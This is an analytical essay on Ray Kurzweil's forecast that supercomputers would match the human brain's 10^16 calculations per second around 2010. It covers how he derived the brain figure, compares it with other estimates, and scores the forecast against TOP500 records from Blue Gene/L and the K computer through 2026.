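# Kurzweil's forecast that supercomputers would match the human brain around 2010

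## What Kurzweil predicted and for when

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil predicted that the world's largest computers would match the human brain in processing power around 2010. He estimated the brain's power at 10^16 (ten quadrillion) calculations per second by scaling up from the few brain regions that researchers had imitated in software. The forecast covered only hardware. Kurzweil expected the software that would make such a machine intelligent to take roughly another fifteen years.

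Kurzweil came to forecasting as an inventor who had led the development of a reading machine for the blind and a synthesizer that could imitate a grand piano. In *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*, a Council on Foreign Relations talk from November 2005, he said that an invention takes two or three years to finish and the world changes in that time, so he had started building mathematical models of where technology was heading. By then ten people were gathering data for him. The models rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, under which the speed, capacity and price-performance of information technology grow exponentially and the doubling time itself shrinks. By his account, the computing power a dollar buys took three years to double in 1900, two years in the middle of the century and about one year by 2005. He expected this growth to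 become so steep in the 2040s that it would break with all earlier human history, a stage he calls the Singularity.

### Measures of computing speed

Kurzweil states the forecast in calculations per second (cps) but does not define a calculation precisely. In chapter 2 he equates a million gigaflops (a gigaflop is a billion floating-point operations per second) with 10^15 cps, which makes one calculation equal to one floating-point operation. In chapter 3 he takes an estimate that the roboticist Hans Moravec made in computer instructions per second and restates it in cps without converting it. This looseness may not matter much for an estimate good to the nearest factor of ten.

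Supercomputer builders use a more precisely defined measure, floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers stored as a string of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. A teraflop/s is 10^12 FLOP/s, a petaflop/s is 10^15 and an exaflop/s is 10^18, so Kurzweil's brain figure, read as FLOP/s, is 10 petaflop/s.

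Kurzweil did not specify whether he meant a supercomputer's peak speed or its Linpack speed, and a machine's peak speed can pass 10^16 FLOP/s when its Linpack speed does not. Peak speed is what all the processors would deliver together if none of them ever had to wait for data. Linpack speed is measured while the machine uses 64-bit arithmetic to solve a dense system of linear equations, in which practically every unknown appears in every equation. Solving n equations takes about two-thirds of n^3 operations, and dividing that count by the running time gives a score in FLOP/s. The TOP500 list ranks the 500 fastest machines by this score every June and November.

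### The wordings in the book

Kurzweil gives the supercomputer date four times in the first three chapters, and the wordings do not quite agree.

| Place | What supercomputers will reach | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 1, list of principles | "the requisite hardware to emulate human intelligence" | "by the end of this decade" |
| Chapter 2, on long-run growth curves | "human brain capability" | "by the end of this decade" |
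| Chapter 2, on an IBM machine | 10^16 calculations per second | "early in the next decade" |
| Chapter 3, on the brain's capacity | "my more conservative estimate of 10^16 cps" | "by early in the next decade" |

The end of the decade means 2009 or 2010, depending on how one counts decades, and "early in the next decade" could mean any time up to about 2013. Kurzweil uses only the later date in sentences that give the figure 10^16.

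Both dates can hold if they refer to different estimates of the brain's capacity. Kurzweil's estimates run from 10^14 to 10^16 cps, and he adopts the highest out of caution. The publicity questions and answers for *The Singularity Is Near* also put some estimates a hundred times below 10^16. A computer of 10^15 cps in 2009 would then have the "requisite hardware" by a middling estimate. Kurzweil doesn't say this explicitly, but he notes in chapter 3 that an IBM machine then under construction would already exceed his lower estimates. If that is what he meant, the end-of-decade promise was fairly safe. The riskier claim is that supercomputers would reach 10^16 cps, which the book dates to the early 2010s.

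Soon after publication, Kurzweil told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that he had projected 2013 for a supercomputer capable of 10^16 calculations per second. A year later, at SC06, the 2006 meeting of the supercomputing industry, he gave 2010 as the date for the same speed.

### How Kurzweil reached the date

Kurzweil starts from two IBM supercomputers. Blue Gene/L, which IBM was building for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was due to be finished around when the book came out, with a projected speed of 3.6 × 10^14 calculations per second (cps). IBM planned its successor, Blue Gene/P, for 2007 at 10^15 cps, which Kurzweil notes is a tenth of what the brain requires. He then extrapolates the trend to forecast that supercomputers would match the brain around 2010.

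Kurzweil does not show the calculation, but it is short. Going from 3.6 × 10^14 to 10^16 is an increase by a factor of about 28, or 4.8 doublings. At one doubling a year, that takes a little under five years, from late 2005 to 2010. If we start from Blue Gene/P in 2007 instead, the remaining factor of ten takes 3.3 doublings, which also leads to 2010.

So the date depends on the starting speed and on the doubling time, and there is room to argue about both.

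The starting speed of 3.6 × 10^14 was a projection for a finished machine. In the summer of 2005, the still incomplete Blue Gene/L held the record at 136.8 teraflop/s, according to The Japan Times' *Japan begins quest for fastest supercomputer* (2005). Reaching 10^16 from that speed takes a 73-fold increase, or 6.2 doublings, which moves the date to the second half of 2011. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), published that August, Kurzweil credited Blue Gene/L with 100 trillion calculations per second. Starting from that figure requires a 100-fold increase and moves the date to early 2012.

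The doubling time matters more. Kurzweil's figure of about one year is for information technology in general, and much of his evidence in chapter 2 concerns what a dollar buys. For instance, the cost of a transistor cycle halved every 1.1 years. The speed of the world's fastest computer also depends on how much a government will spend on one machine. Some of his own measurements also show slower doubling. Comparing the computer he used as a student in 1967 with his personal computer of 2004, he finds 24 doublings of processing per dollar in 37 years, or one every 18.5 months, before he adjusts for better memory and software. At that pace, 4.8 doublings take 7.4 years and end in early 2013. He gave the same year in his New York talk, so he must have assumed in his chart that supercomputer speed takes longer than a year to double.

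None of these choices moves the date by more than about three years, because Kurzweil assumes that computing power grows exponentially. If the brain needed ten times as much computing as he thought, one doubling a year would make up the difference in 3.3 years. In chapter 3 he argues that an estimate a thousand times too low would delay the Singularity by only about eight years, and one a billion times too low by about twenty-one. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, which he fits into eight years because he expects the doubling time to keep shrinking. This all depends on exponential growth continuing.

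### The two Japanese machines

The firm date of 2010 seems to owe much to news from Japan. In *Ray Kurzweil* (2006), an interview in Computerworld's issue of 9 January 2006, Kurzweil repeated that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to emulate all the regions of the brain. He added that Japan "just announced two supercomputers that will achieve that by 2010." He had made the same remark in New York on 30 November 2005, where he dated the announcement to a month earlier and presented it as a sign that his forecasts err on the side of caution. Kurzweil (2007) used it that way again and placed the news six weeks after the book's release.

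One of the two machines was a supercomputer planned by Japan's technology ministry. The Japan Times reported on 26 July 2005 that the ministry wanted it to run at 10 petaflop/s, which is exactly 10^16 FLOP/s. The ministry expected to spend 80 to 100 billion yen and to finish in 2010, "if all goes as planned". By late November, according to Web Japan's *Super Competition* (2005), the plan had become a seven-year project running through 2012, with the computer due in fiscal 2010, which in Japan ended in March 2011. The ministry had budgeted 4 billion yen for the first year.

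Kurzweil named neither machine, and the second is hard to identify because the press reports on the 10-petaflop project describe a single computer. IT World Canada covered another programme of the same ministry, with the manufacturers NEC and Hitachi and several universities, but its target was just over 3 petaflop/s, less than a third of 10^16, by 2011 at the earliest. The timing also fits poorly, since newspapers reported the 10-petaflop plan about two months before the book went on sale. Kurzweil may have had a later announcement in mind or merged two projects of different size.

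Either way, Kurzweil's evidence was a ministry's intention to build a machine, and most of the money was still to come. Such plans varied a lot. The same Japan Times article mentions an American plan for a petaflop computer by 2010, three years later than Kurzweil, following IBM, expected Blue Gene/P to reach that speed.

### The forecast of 1999

Kurzweil had made a bolder version of this prediction in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He forecast that by 2009 supercomputers would match at least the hardware capacity of the human brain, which he then put at 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second. His 2005 book halved the target and set a later date.

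Halving the target should have brought the date forward. At one doubling a year, a forecast of 2 × 10^16 for 2009 implies 10^16 for 2008. "Early in the next decade" is perhaps three to five years later than that, a delay introduced within six years of forecasting. Yet Kurzweil introduces the date in chapter 3 with the words "In line with my earlier predictions".

After the deadline for the 1999 version had passed, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. He marked this one "essentially correct", a grade he used for forecasts that he expected to come true within a year or a few years. IBM was then building a 20-petaflop machine named Sequoia and planned to have it running in 2012. One critic had called the supercomputer forecast "wildly, laughably wrong". Kurzweil replied that the 1999 book had set its predictions by decades and that his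 opponents usually expect him to be off by decades or centuries, so a gap of a few years leaves his picture of the future intact. That is a reasonable defence of the general trend but a much weaker defence of this particular number, because three years at one doubling a year is a factor of eight.

### The dates that follow

In the book, the supercomputer is the first of several milestones. The next is a $1,000 personal computer with the same power, 10^16 cps, by around 2020. Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar puts that computer in 2025, and he gets to 2020 by adding two shortcuts. Chips designed for one repetitive task could improve price-performance a thousandfold, which he counts as eight years saved. Software could also borrow computing capacity from other computers on the Internet, since he says at least 99 percent of that capacity went unused.

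Kurzweil expects the software to come after the hardware, with "effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s". He thinks these will come from scanning the brain in increasing detail and working out what each region does. His dates for the software also vary slightly. In chapter 3 he puts it about a decade after the $1,000 hardware, so around 2030, and he told Computerworld that there would be an accurate simulation of every brain region by the late 2020s.

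With both the hardware and software in place, Kurzweil expects a computer to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2002, Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor staked $20,000 on whether a machine would pass by 2029, with the winner choosing which foundation receives the money. Kurzweil expects the Singularity around 2045.

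Kurzweil deliberately left a long gap between the first date and the others because he considered hardware "necessary but not sufficient", a line highlighted in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an outline of his book by the research group AI Impacts. He argues that knowledge of the brain is growing exponentially and so will yield the software in time. AI Impacts objects that he never measures that progress in years or compares it with the pace of the hardware. For the supercomputer date, by contrast, he had a starting speed and a growth rate to extrapolate from.

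## How Kurzweil arrived at 10^16 for the brain

In chapter 3 of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil bases his brain figure on software imitations of three small parts of the nervous system. He notes how much computing each one needs and scales that amount up to the whole brain.

Kurzweil calls these imitations functional simulations. They reproduce what a brain region does without modelling each of its neurons. A neuron-level simulation models the individual neurons and the synapses, the connections through which one neuron signals another. This takes far more computing, up to about 10^19 cps by Kurzweil's estimate. He thinks a functional simulation is enough to recreate human intellect, pattern recognition and emotional intelligence. Only "uploading" a particular person, with all their memories and personality, might require a neuron-level simulation.

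### From three small regions to a whole brain

Hans Moravec's estimate starts with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which begins processing an image before the brain receives it. As Kurzweil reports the argument, the retina is about two centimetres wide and half a millimetre thick, and a fifth of that thickness does the processing. This tissue tells light from dark and detects motion in about a million small patches of the image. Moravec counted ten million such detections a second, or ten per patch. From decades of building vision systems for robots, he judged that a program needs about 100 computer instructions to make one detection as well as a human eye does:

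10^7 detections per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second

The processing tissue weighs 0.02 grams, and the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much. Multiplying 10^9 instructions per second by 75,000 gives 7.5 × 10^13, or roughly 10^14, for the brain.

Moravec based the 100 instructions on robot-vision methods, not on a study of the retina's circuitry. Kurzweil explains in a note that Moravec developed these methods independently of biology and that people noticed the resemblance afterwards. The figure is therefore an estimate of the computation a robot needs to do a similar job. Kurzweil considers that good enough, since the aim is to produce the same result.

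The next estimate comes from hearing. Lloyd Watts founded a company, Audience, that built sound-processing software modelled on the human auditory system. People locate a sound partly by the tiny difference between the times it reaches their two ears. Watts's software used such cues, along with pitch and features of speech, to separate the speakers in a teleconference. Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does would take 10^11 cps. According to Kurzweil, the brain regions that do this contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so he multiplies by a thousand:

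10^11 cps × 1,000 = 10^14 cps

Because of the words "at least", 10^14 is the most this calculation can give. If those regions held 1 percent of the neurons, for example, the multiplier would be 100 and the answer 10^13.

For the last estimate, Kurzweil uses a University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The simulation represented what a region of 10^4 neurons does and needed about 10^8 cps, which comes to 10^4 cps per neuron. For the brain's estimated 10^11 neurons:

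10^4 cps per neuron × 10^11 neurons = 10^15 cps

Kurzweil then adopts 10^16, ten times the cerebellum estimate and a hundred times the other two, because the reverse engineering of the brain was still at an early stage. He gives no calculation for this margin. The margin made his forecast harder to meet, because Blue Gene/P alone would have reached a target of 10^15.

### Counting signals between neurons

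Kurzweil's figure from 1999, 2 × 10^16, came from a different calculation. It starts with 10^11 neurons that have about 10^3 connections each, or 10^14 connections in all. A neuron needs about five milliseconds to reset after firing, so each connection can carry up to 200 signals a second:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections × 200 signals per second = 2 × 10^16 signals per second

If each signal counts as one calculation, this is the brain's speed. In *The Singularity*, a talk published on the website Edge, Kurzweil repeats the figure and describes a hundred trillion connections all computing at once.

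The 2005 book also contains this calculation, with the result rounded down to 10^16, but Kurzweil uses it there to estimate the computation needed for a neuron-level simulation. A signal arriving at a synapse sets off complicated interactions in the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives input. Kurzweil allows 10^3 calculations to capture the effects of each signal, which brings the total to about 10^19 cps. He regards this as an upper bound and notes that most simulations use considerably fewer calculations per signal.

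Kurzweil arrived at nearly the same number in two ways, by counting signals in 1999 and by making a functional estimate with a safety margin in 2005. The match does not confirm the number, because he chose the margin himself and, by his later reckoning, one calculation per signal could be a thousand times too few for a simulation that follows every neuron.

The signal count may also be too high. A neuron with that reset time could fire at most two hundred times a second, and most neurons fire far less often. At an average of one signal a second, the same 10^14 connections carry only 10^14 signals a second.

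Kurzweil estimates human memory at the same two levels of detail. An expert knows about 10^5 "chunks" of a subject, such as the board positions a chess master recognises. If professional knowledge is 1 percent of what a person knows, the total is 10^7 chunks. Based on his experience designing pattern-recognition systems, he allows 10^6 bits per chunk, which gives 10^13 bits. Recording the state of every connection instead, at 10^4 bits for each of 10^14 connections, takes 10^18 bits. The two memory estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, compared with 1,000 for the speed estimates.

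### Can one region stand for the rest?

Moravec scales up by weight, while the hearing and cerebellum estimates scale up by number of neurons. These methods can give different results because neurons aren't spread evenly through the brain. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), points out that the human cerebellum has more neurons than the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that plays the biggest role in higher-order functions. The cerebellum has roughly four-fifths of the brain's neurons but about a tenth of its weight.

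Redoing the Texas estimate shows how much this matters. At 10^4 cps per neuron, a cerebellum with 8 × 10^10 neurons needs 8 × 10^14 cps. Scaling up by weight, as Moravec did, gives ten times that for the whole brain, or 8 × 10^15 cps. The change of method alone raises the estimate eightfold and uses up nearly all of Kurzweil's margin.

Most neurons in the cerebellum are tiny and have only a handful of incoming connections, whereas a large neuron in the neocortex has thousands. A figure for computation per neuron measured in the cerebellum could easily be too low for the neocortex.

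A more basic problem is that all three estimates come from regions that handle the senses or movement, and none from regions responsible for language, planning or abstract reasoning. Engineers could only imitate regions whose function they understood, and those may also need the least computation to imitate.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) gives estimates of this type less weight than those based on the brain's mechanisms. This is partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain, and partly because it is uncertain how much computing it takes to reproduce everything the retina does. Some estimates based on neural-network models of retinal neurons are higher, although Carlsmith considers them very weak evidence.

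Kurzweil argues that the agreement among his estimates "corroborates the approach". It helps a little, because three teams worked on different tissues with different software, and a gross error in one calculation would probably have made the estimates differ much more. But the estimates could agree and still share an error. If thinking takes a hundred times more computing per neuron than sensing or moving, for example, all three are too low.

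The estimates also rely on the software's makers to judge what counts as human-level performance. Moravec and Watts both supplied figures from their own work for how much computation the software needed. Kurzweil discloses that he invested in and was a director of Moravec's robotics company, Seegrid, and that he advised Watts's company, Audience.

### Whether molecules count as computing

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that molecular processes do some of the brain's computing. If so, an estimate based only on neurons and their connections omits part of that computing.

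Kurzweil quotes a similar argument from the computational neuroscientist Anthony Bell. Molecular processes affect how strongly a neuron responds to incoming signals, how readily and in what patterns it fires, and whether it forms new synapses. Neurons also influence one another outside their synapses, through local electric fields and nitric oxide that diffuses across cell membranes. Bell concludes that an honest student of these mechanisms "would have to reject the neuron level as a separate computing level".

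Kurzweil accepts that real synapses are far more complex than the simple models, but he denies that a simulation has to include all of that complexity. His main analogy is the artificial pancreas. Companies were testing devices that measure blood glucose and keep it within a healthy range by releasing insulin, without simulating the organ's cells. He adds that a detailed model of one of those cells would be harder to write than a model of how millions of them regulate insulin together. He also thinks that most of a neuron's complexity serves to keep the cell alive.

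Kurzweil replies further in his discussion of the physical limits of computing. He estimates that the particles in a one-kilogram rock change state about 10^42 times per second, yet the rock does no useful computing. A count of physical events is therefore a poor measure of computing power. He proposes counting only the work that the simplest method would need to get the same result, so he uses 10^16 rather than 10^19 when he rates the brain's efficiency.

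The rock is a good argument against just adding up molecular events. But Bell's point still holds, because the processes on Bell's list change which signals a neuron sends. Whether a simulation can leave them out depends on what the circuit does. Doctors know that the pancreas's job is to keep glucose within a certain range, so they can check whether a simple device does it. Carlsmith reports that neuroscientists don't know what task most neural circuits perform, especially outside the systems for sensing and movement. Without knowing the task, they can't easily tell which details a simulation can omit.

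More data may not settle this quickly. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and alter any part of the chip, yet their analysis did not meaningfully describe how it processes information.

Much of the disagreement among experts is therefore about who bears the burden of proof. Some of those Carlsmith interviewed start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the full biological complexity and ask for evidence that a simplification keeps everything that matters. Kurzweil belongs with the first group. His evidence is strongest for the kinds of regions he used, and extending it to the rest of the brain is speculative.

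### Other estimates

Kurzweil's number was on the high side among those who thought computers were about to catch up with the brain. *Computers to rival humans, predicts IBM exec* (Modha, 2007) quotes a keynote speech by Alfred Zollar, who ran IBM's Tivoli Software division. Zollar predicted that supercomputers would perform 10^15 calculations per second by 2010 and so operate "at the same speed as the human brain". He gave the same year as Kurzweil, but his figure for the brain was a tenth of Kurzweil's 10^16.

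Estimates for simulating the brain's biology run much higher. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, estimates the computing power needed at increasing levels of detail. A model of groups of neurons would need about 10^15 FLOP/s, and a network of individually firing neurons 10^18. Modelling the electrical behaviour inside each neuron raises the figure to 10^22, and adding the cell's chemistry raises it to 10^25. The level of detail therefore changes the estimate by ten orders of magnitude, far more than any of the doubts about weights and neuron counts.

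Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's cognitive tasks, a question close to Kurzweil's, and consulted more than 30 experts. His preferred method estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce its performance. He considers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible, and Kurzweil's 10^16 is towards the upper end of that range.

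Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10 percent. By these estimates, 10^16 is probably enough too, but it has a real chance of falling short, possibly by a wide margin. Carlsmith stresses that the probabilities are personal judgements and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He also warns that his choice of interviewees may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

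He also does not claim to have found the minimum computing needed to match what the brain does. The brain's way of performing a task may not be the most efficient, and Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than that it is necessary. The same applies to Kurzweil's estimates. If Watts's program can locate sounds with 10^11 cps, a better program might need less.

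All of these figures measure calculation, but brains and computers also have to move information around. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares them on that basis. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how fast a computer can follow the links in a large network. AI Impacts treats the brain as such a network and estimates its performance at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. At the ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s in existing supercomputers, this is equivalent to roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Kurzweil's 10^16 is at the bottom of that range, so a supercomputer with the same ratio might need up to thirty times his figure to move information as fast as a brain. Carlsmith discusses communication-based estimates only briefly and has not vetted them.

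## When supercomputers reached 10^16

A supercomputer first passed 10^16 FLOP/s on Linpack in October 2011, when the K computer in Kobe, Japan, scored 10.51 petaflop/s. That missed "by the end of this decade" by nine months, even if the decade ran to December 2010, but met "early in the next decade".

### From Blue Gene/L to K

In June 2005 the half-built Blue Gene/L held the record at 136.8 teraflop/s. Kurzweil expected its successor, Blue Gene/P, to reach a petaflop/s in 2007. IBM announced Blue Gene/P in June of that year, but *IBM triples performance of World’s Fastest Computer and breaks the “Quadrillion” Barrier* (Modha, 2007) quotes the company as saying only that the design "scales" past a petaflop/s. A customer still had to buy a system that large. Two weeks later, IBM was hoping to be the first company to pass that mark, according to *IBM to Break Petaflops Barrier with Blue Gene/P*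 (Morgan, 2007).

IBM was the first to reach a petaflop/s, in June 2008, but it did so with Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, rather than with a Blue Gene/P. The November 2011 ranking from TOP500 (2011) lists ten machines above a petaflop/s, none of them a Blue Gene/P.

After Roadrunner, the record rose slowly at first. Jaguar, a Cray machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, took the lead in November 2009 with 1.76 petaflop/s. China's Tianhe-1A overtook it a year later with 2.57 petaflop/s and still held the record at the end of 2010.

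The K computer was only partly built when it entered the TOP500 list in June 2011 with 8.16 petaflop/s, more than the next five machines combined, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system June 2011 to November 2011*. The research institute RIKEN and the manufacturer Fujitsu installed the last of its 864 racks in August. On 7 and 8 October, the finished machine ran Linpack for more than 29 hours, and none of its 88,128 processors failed.

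The computer that Japan's technology ministry was planning in 2005 became K. RIKEN's *K computer Achieves Goal of 10 Petaflops* (2011) explains that the name comes from *kei*, the Japanese word for 10^16, and that a Linpack score of 10 petaflop/s was an official national target. The developers reached this target about half a year after the ministry's original deadline, the end of fiscal 2010. Some researchers had early access from April 2011, but RIKEN did not plan to open K for general use until November 2012.

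The table shows the first TOP500 list on which the fastest machine exceeded each speed.

| Speed in FLOP/s | TOP500 list | Machine | Linpack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | June 2005 | Blue Gene/L, United States | 0.137 petaflop/s |
| 10^15 | June 2008 | Roadrunner, United States | 1.03 petaflop/s |
| 10^16 | November 2011 | K, Japan | 10.5 petaflop/s |
| 2 × 10^16 | June 2013 | Tianhe-2, China | 33.9 petaflop/s |
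| 10^18 | June 2022 | Frontier, United States | 1.10 exaflop/s |
| 10^19 | not by November 2026 | LineShine, China, is closest | 2.20 exaflop/s |

LineShine, in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 and kept it in November, when TOP500 (2026) reported no change among the top ten.

### How the forecast scores

If the target was 10^16, Kurzweil's forecast of "by the end of this decade" was wrong, and so was the date of 2010 that he gave at SC06. Tianhe-1A, the fastest supercomputer at the end of 2010, had about a quarter of that speed. If the decade is counted as ending in 2009, the record-holder was Jaguar, with less than a fifth of that speed, and K reached 10^16 twenty-one months late.

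In the book's publicity questions and answers, Kurzweil wrote more vaguely that supercomputers would hit 10^16 "around the end of this decade". The K computer did so in October 2011, which is arguably close enough. That date clearly fits "early in the next decade", and it is more than a year ahead of 2013, the date Kurzweil gave in New York.

The versions of the forecast that say "end of the decade" came true if they refer to Kurzweil's middle estimate of 10^15, which Roadrunner passed in 2008. But the publicity answer counts against that reading because it puts 10^16 and the end of the decade in the same sentence.

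Kurzweil's growth rate was about right. From the half-built Blue Gene/L to K, the record rose 77-fold in a little over six years, doubling almost exactly once a year. This slightly overstates the growth, since Blue Gene/L was about to get much bigger. Starting from the 3.6 × 10^14 that IBM projected for the finished machine, the record doubled about every 15 months.

Some of this was luck, because a single large project can move the record by years. K was four times as fast as the runner-up in November 2011. Without K, Tianhe-1A would have held the record until IBM's Sequoia scored 16.3 petaflop/s in June 2012, which would still have put the arrival of 10^16 early in the decade.

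### Kurzweil's own marking

Kurzweil published a review of his predictions in October 2010, a year before K reached 10^16, but he did not grade the supercomputer forecast from his 2005 book. The review covers ten predictions for 2010, all from one page of chapter 6, while the supercomputer dates are in the first three chapters. He counts any of those ten predictions as "essentially correct" if it comes true in 2011, 2012 or even 2013.

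K would pass under that rule. Kurzweil justifies the leeway by saying that the book has a page on 2010 and then jumps to 2030, so he was only trying to describe life around those times. That is a weak justification, because the sentence includes the words "by the end of this decade".

Kurzweil rated his 1999 forecast of 2 × 10^16 "essentially correct", citing Roadrunner, which ran at about a twentieth of the target, and the planned Sequoia. The editor of his website, The Kurzweil Library, had already written in *IBM Building Next Generation of BlueGene Supercomputers* (2009) that IBM's plan for Sequoia "precisely matches" his 2005 prediction for early in the next decade. A single machine due in 2012 can hardly confirm both that prediction and one for 2009.

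Sequoia's 20 petaflop/s was also its peak speed. Its Linpack score never reached 2 × 10^16, and Tianhe-2 became the first supercomputer to pass that figure in June 2013.

The next item in the review is harder to defend. In 1999 Kurzweil had predicted that people would combine unused computers on the Internet into virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain, and he marked this "correct". His main example was Folding@home, a Stanford University project in which volunteers' computers simulate how proteins fold. It ran at 3.874 petaflop/s, which he called "almost one quarter" of the brain's speed. It was less than a fifth of his 1999 figure. He also cited an analyst's guess that Google had 20 to 100 petaflop/s by 2008. That would be enough, but the prediction was about unused computers on the Internet, not a company's own servers.

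Critics had complained about this kind of marking before. In IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, the science writer John Rennie argued that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". Rennie pointed out that Kurzweil objects to literal readings of his predictions but relies on their precise wording to defend them. The blogger Michael Anissimov, who had listed seven apparent failures, had never seen Kurzweil plainly admit a mistake.

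In January 2010 Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in the 1999 book and rated 94 percent of them correct or essentially correct. By October he counted 147 and rated 86 percent that way.

The supercomputer forecast has a number and a rough date, so it is easier to check than most of the predictions Rennie discusses. Another of his complaints, that Kurzweil's clearest successes often lack originality, applies better here, because anyone who had read about the Japanese plan in the summer of 2005 could have made much the same forecast.

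The 1999 version is a better test of Kurzweil's method, because nobody was building a 20-petaflop machine then. The fastest computer of 1999 ran at about 2 teraflop/s, so he was predicting a ten-thousandfold increase in ten years. The increase took about fourteen years. That is a good result for such a large forecast, and the best argument for grading it leniently. However, Kurzweil took up forecasting to time his inventions, and a delay of three and a half years could cause an invention to fail.

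By 2012 Kurzweil was emphasising a lower figure for the brain. In a Q&A about his book *How to Create a Mind* (2012), on a page titled *About The Author*, he explains that he rederived the brain's speed and again got 10^14 cps. If 10^14 is right, supercomputers matched the brain in June 2005, before *The Singularity Is Near* came out.

### Other measures of speed

Using peak speed instead of Linpack hardly changes the date. Tianhe-1A had a peak of 4.70 petaflop/s at the end of 2010, less than half of 10^16. K's peak had passed 10^16 by August 2011, when its last racks were installed, about two months before the Linpack run.

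The precision of the arithmetic matters more. Tianhe-1A's processors could do about twice as many operations per second on 32-bit numbers as on the 64-bit numbers Linpack uses, so in November 2010 its 32-bit peak was about 9.4 petaflop/s, 6 percent short of 10^16. By this generous measure, the end-of-decade forecast nearly came true.

Chips designed for AI have since made low-precision arithmetic much faster. The HPL-MxP benchmark lets a computer use lower precision for much of the work. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives an HPL-MxP score of 16.7 exaflop/s for El Capitan, an American machine that scores 1.8 on ordinary Linpack. Two other American machines, Aurora and Frontier, score above 11 on HPL-MxP. All three therefore exceed 10^19, Kurzweil's upper bound for a neuron-level simulation. No machine has come close to that figure on Linpack.

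Clusters built for AI can reach these speeds too. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Ten of them match Kurzweil's figure for the brain, and ten thousand match his upper bound.

Counting distributed computing projects would not have made the 2010 date correct. Folding@home's total speed that year exceeded Tianhe-1A's Linpack score but was well short of 10^16. In spring 2020, when volunteers joined to help with coronavirus research, its organisers reported a total above 10^18, two years before Frontier reached that speed. Such totals add up the speeds of computers that barely communicate. That arrangement suits protein folding because each computer can spend hours on its own piece of the problem. It would work badly for Linpack, where the equations all depend on one another, and probably for a brain simulation.

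The date is years later on HPCG, a more demanding benchmark that imitates scientific programs in which processors spend much of their time waiting for data. LineShine scores only 22 petaflop/s on it, 1 percent of its Linpack result. Just three other machines exceed 10 petaflop/s, and the first to do so was Japan's Fugaku, in 2020. If simulating a brain is more like running HPCG than Linpack, supercomputers reached 10^16 about ten years after Kurzweil's date.

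### Would a thousandfold error cost eight years?

Kurzweil claimed that a thousandfold error in the brain figure would delay his forecast by only eight years, which requires computing power to grow a thousandfold in that time. The fastest supercomputers have improved far more slowly since K. The record rose from 10.51 petaflop/s in November 2011 to 2,198 in November 2026, a 209-fold increase, or one doubling every 23 months. Eight years after K, it was only 14 times higher. At the average pace since 2011, a thousandfold increase takes about 19 years, and the record will pass 10^19 flop/s around 2031.

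Growth has slowed across the whole list. The 500 machines had a combined speed of 74.2 petaflop/s in November 2011, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2011). The Chinese journalist 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, puts the total for November 2026 at 19.57 exaflop/s. Between those dates the total doubled every 22 months, but over the latest six months it grew by only 4.4 percent.

Some of the increase came from using more electricity. K drew 12.7 megawatts, while LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, according to the June 2026 list from TOP500 (2026). Operations per watt have therefore risen about 63-fold in fifteen years.

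The AI researcher Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, also expected faster growth than occurred. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post written at the turn of 2010, he extrapolated from earlier Linpack records and predicted about 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. Supercomputers reached 10^18 FLOP/s two years late, and reaching 10^20 before 2030 would now require a 45-fold increase in about three years.

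The record is an imperfect test of the eight-year claim, though, because that claim is about price-performance. As AI Impacts reconstructs the argument, Kurzweil reaches 2045 by combining how much computing a dollar will buy with how much the world spends on computing.

Graphics cards allow a rough check on the price. Kurzweil's example in his review of what a $1,000 computer could do in 2009 is Nvidia's GTX 280, which had a peak of 0.9 teraflop/s and cost about $500. In 2017, Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti offered about 11 teraflop/s for $699. That is roughly nine times as much computing per dollar, whereas his claim implies a thousand times as much.

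Higher spending has made up much of the difference, but most of the money has gone into AI data centres. Only 27 supercomputers on the November 2026 list are new, the fewest since the ranking began in 1993. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to the data centres' demand for hardware.

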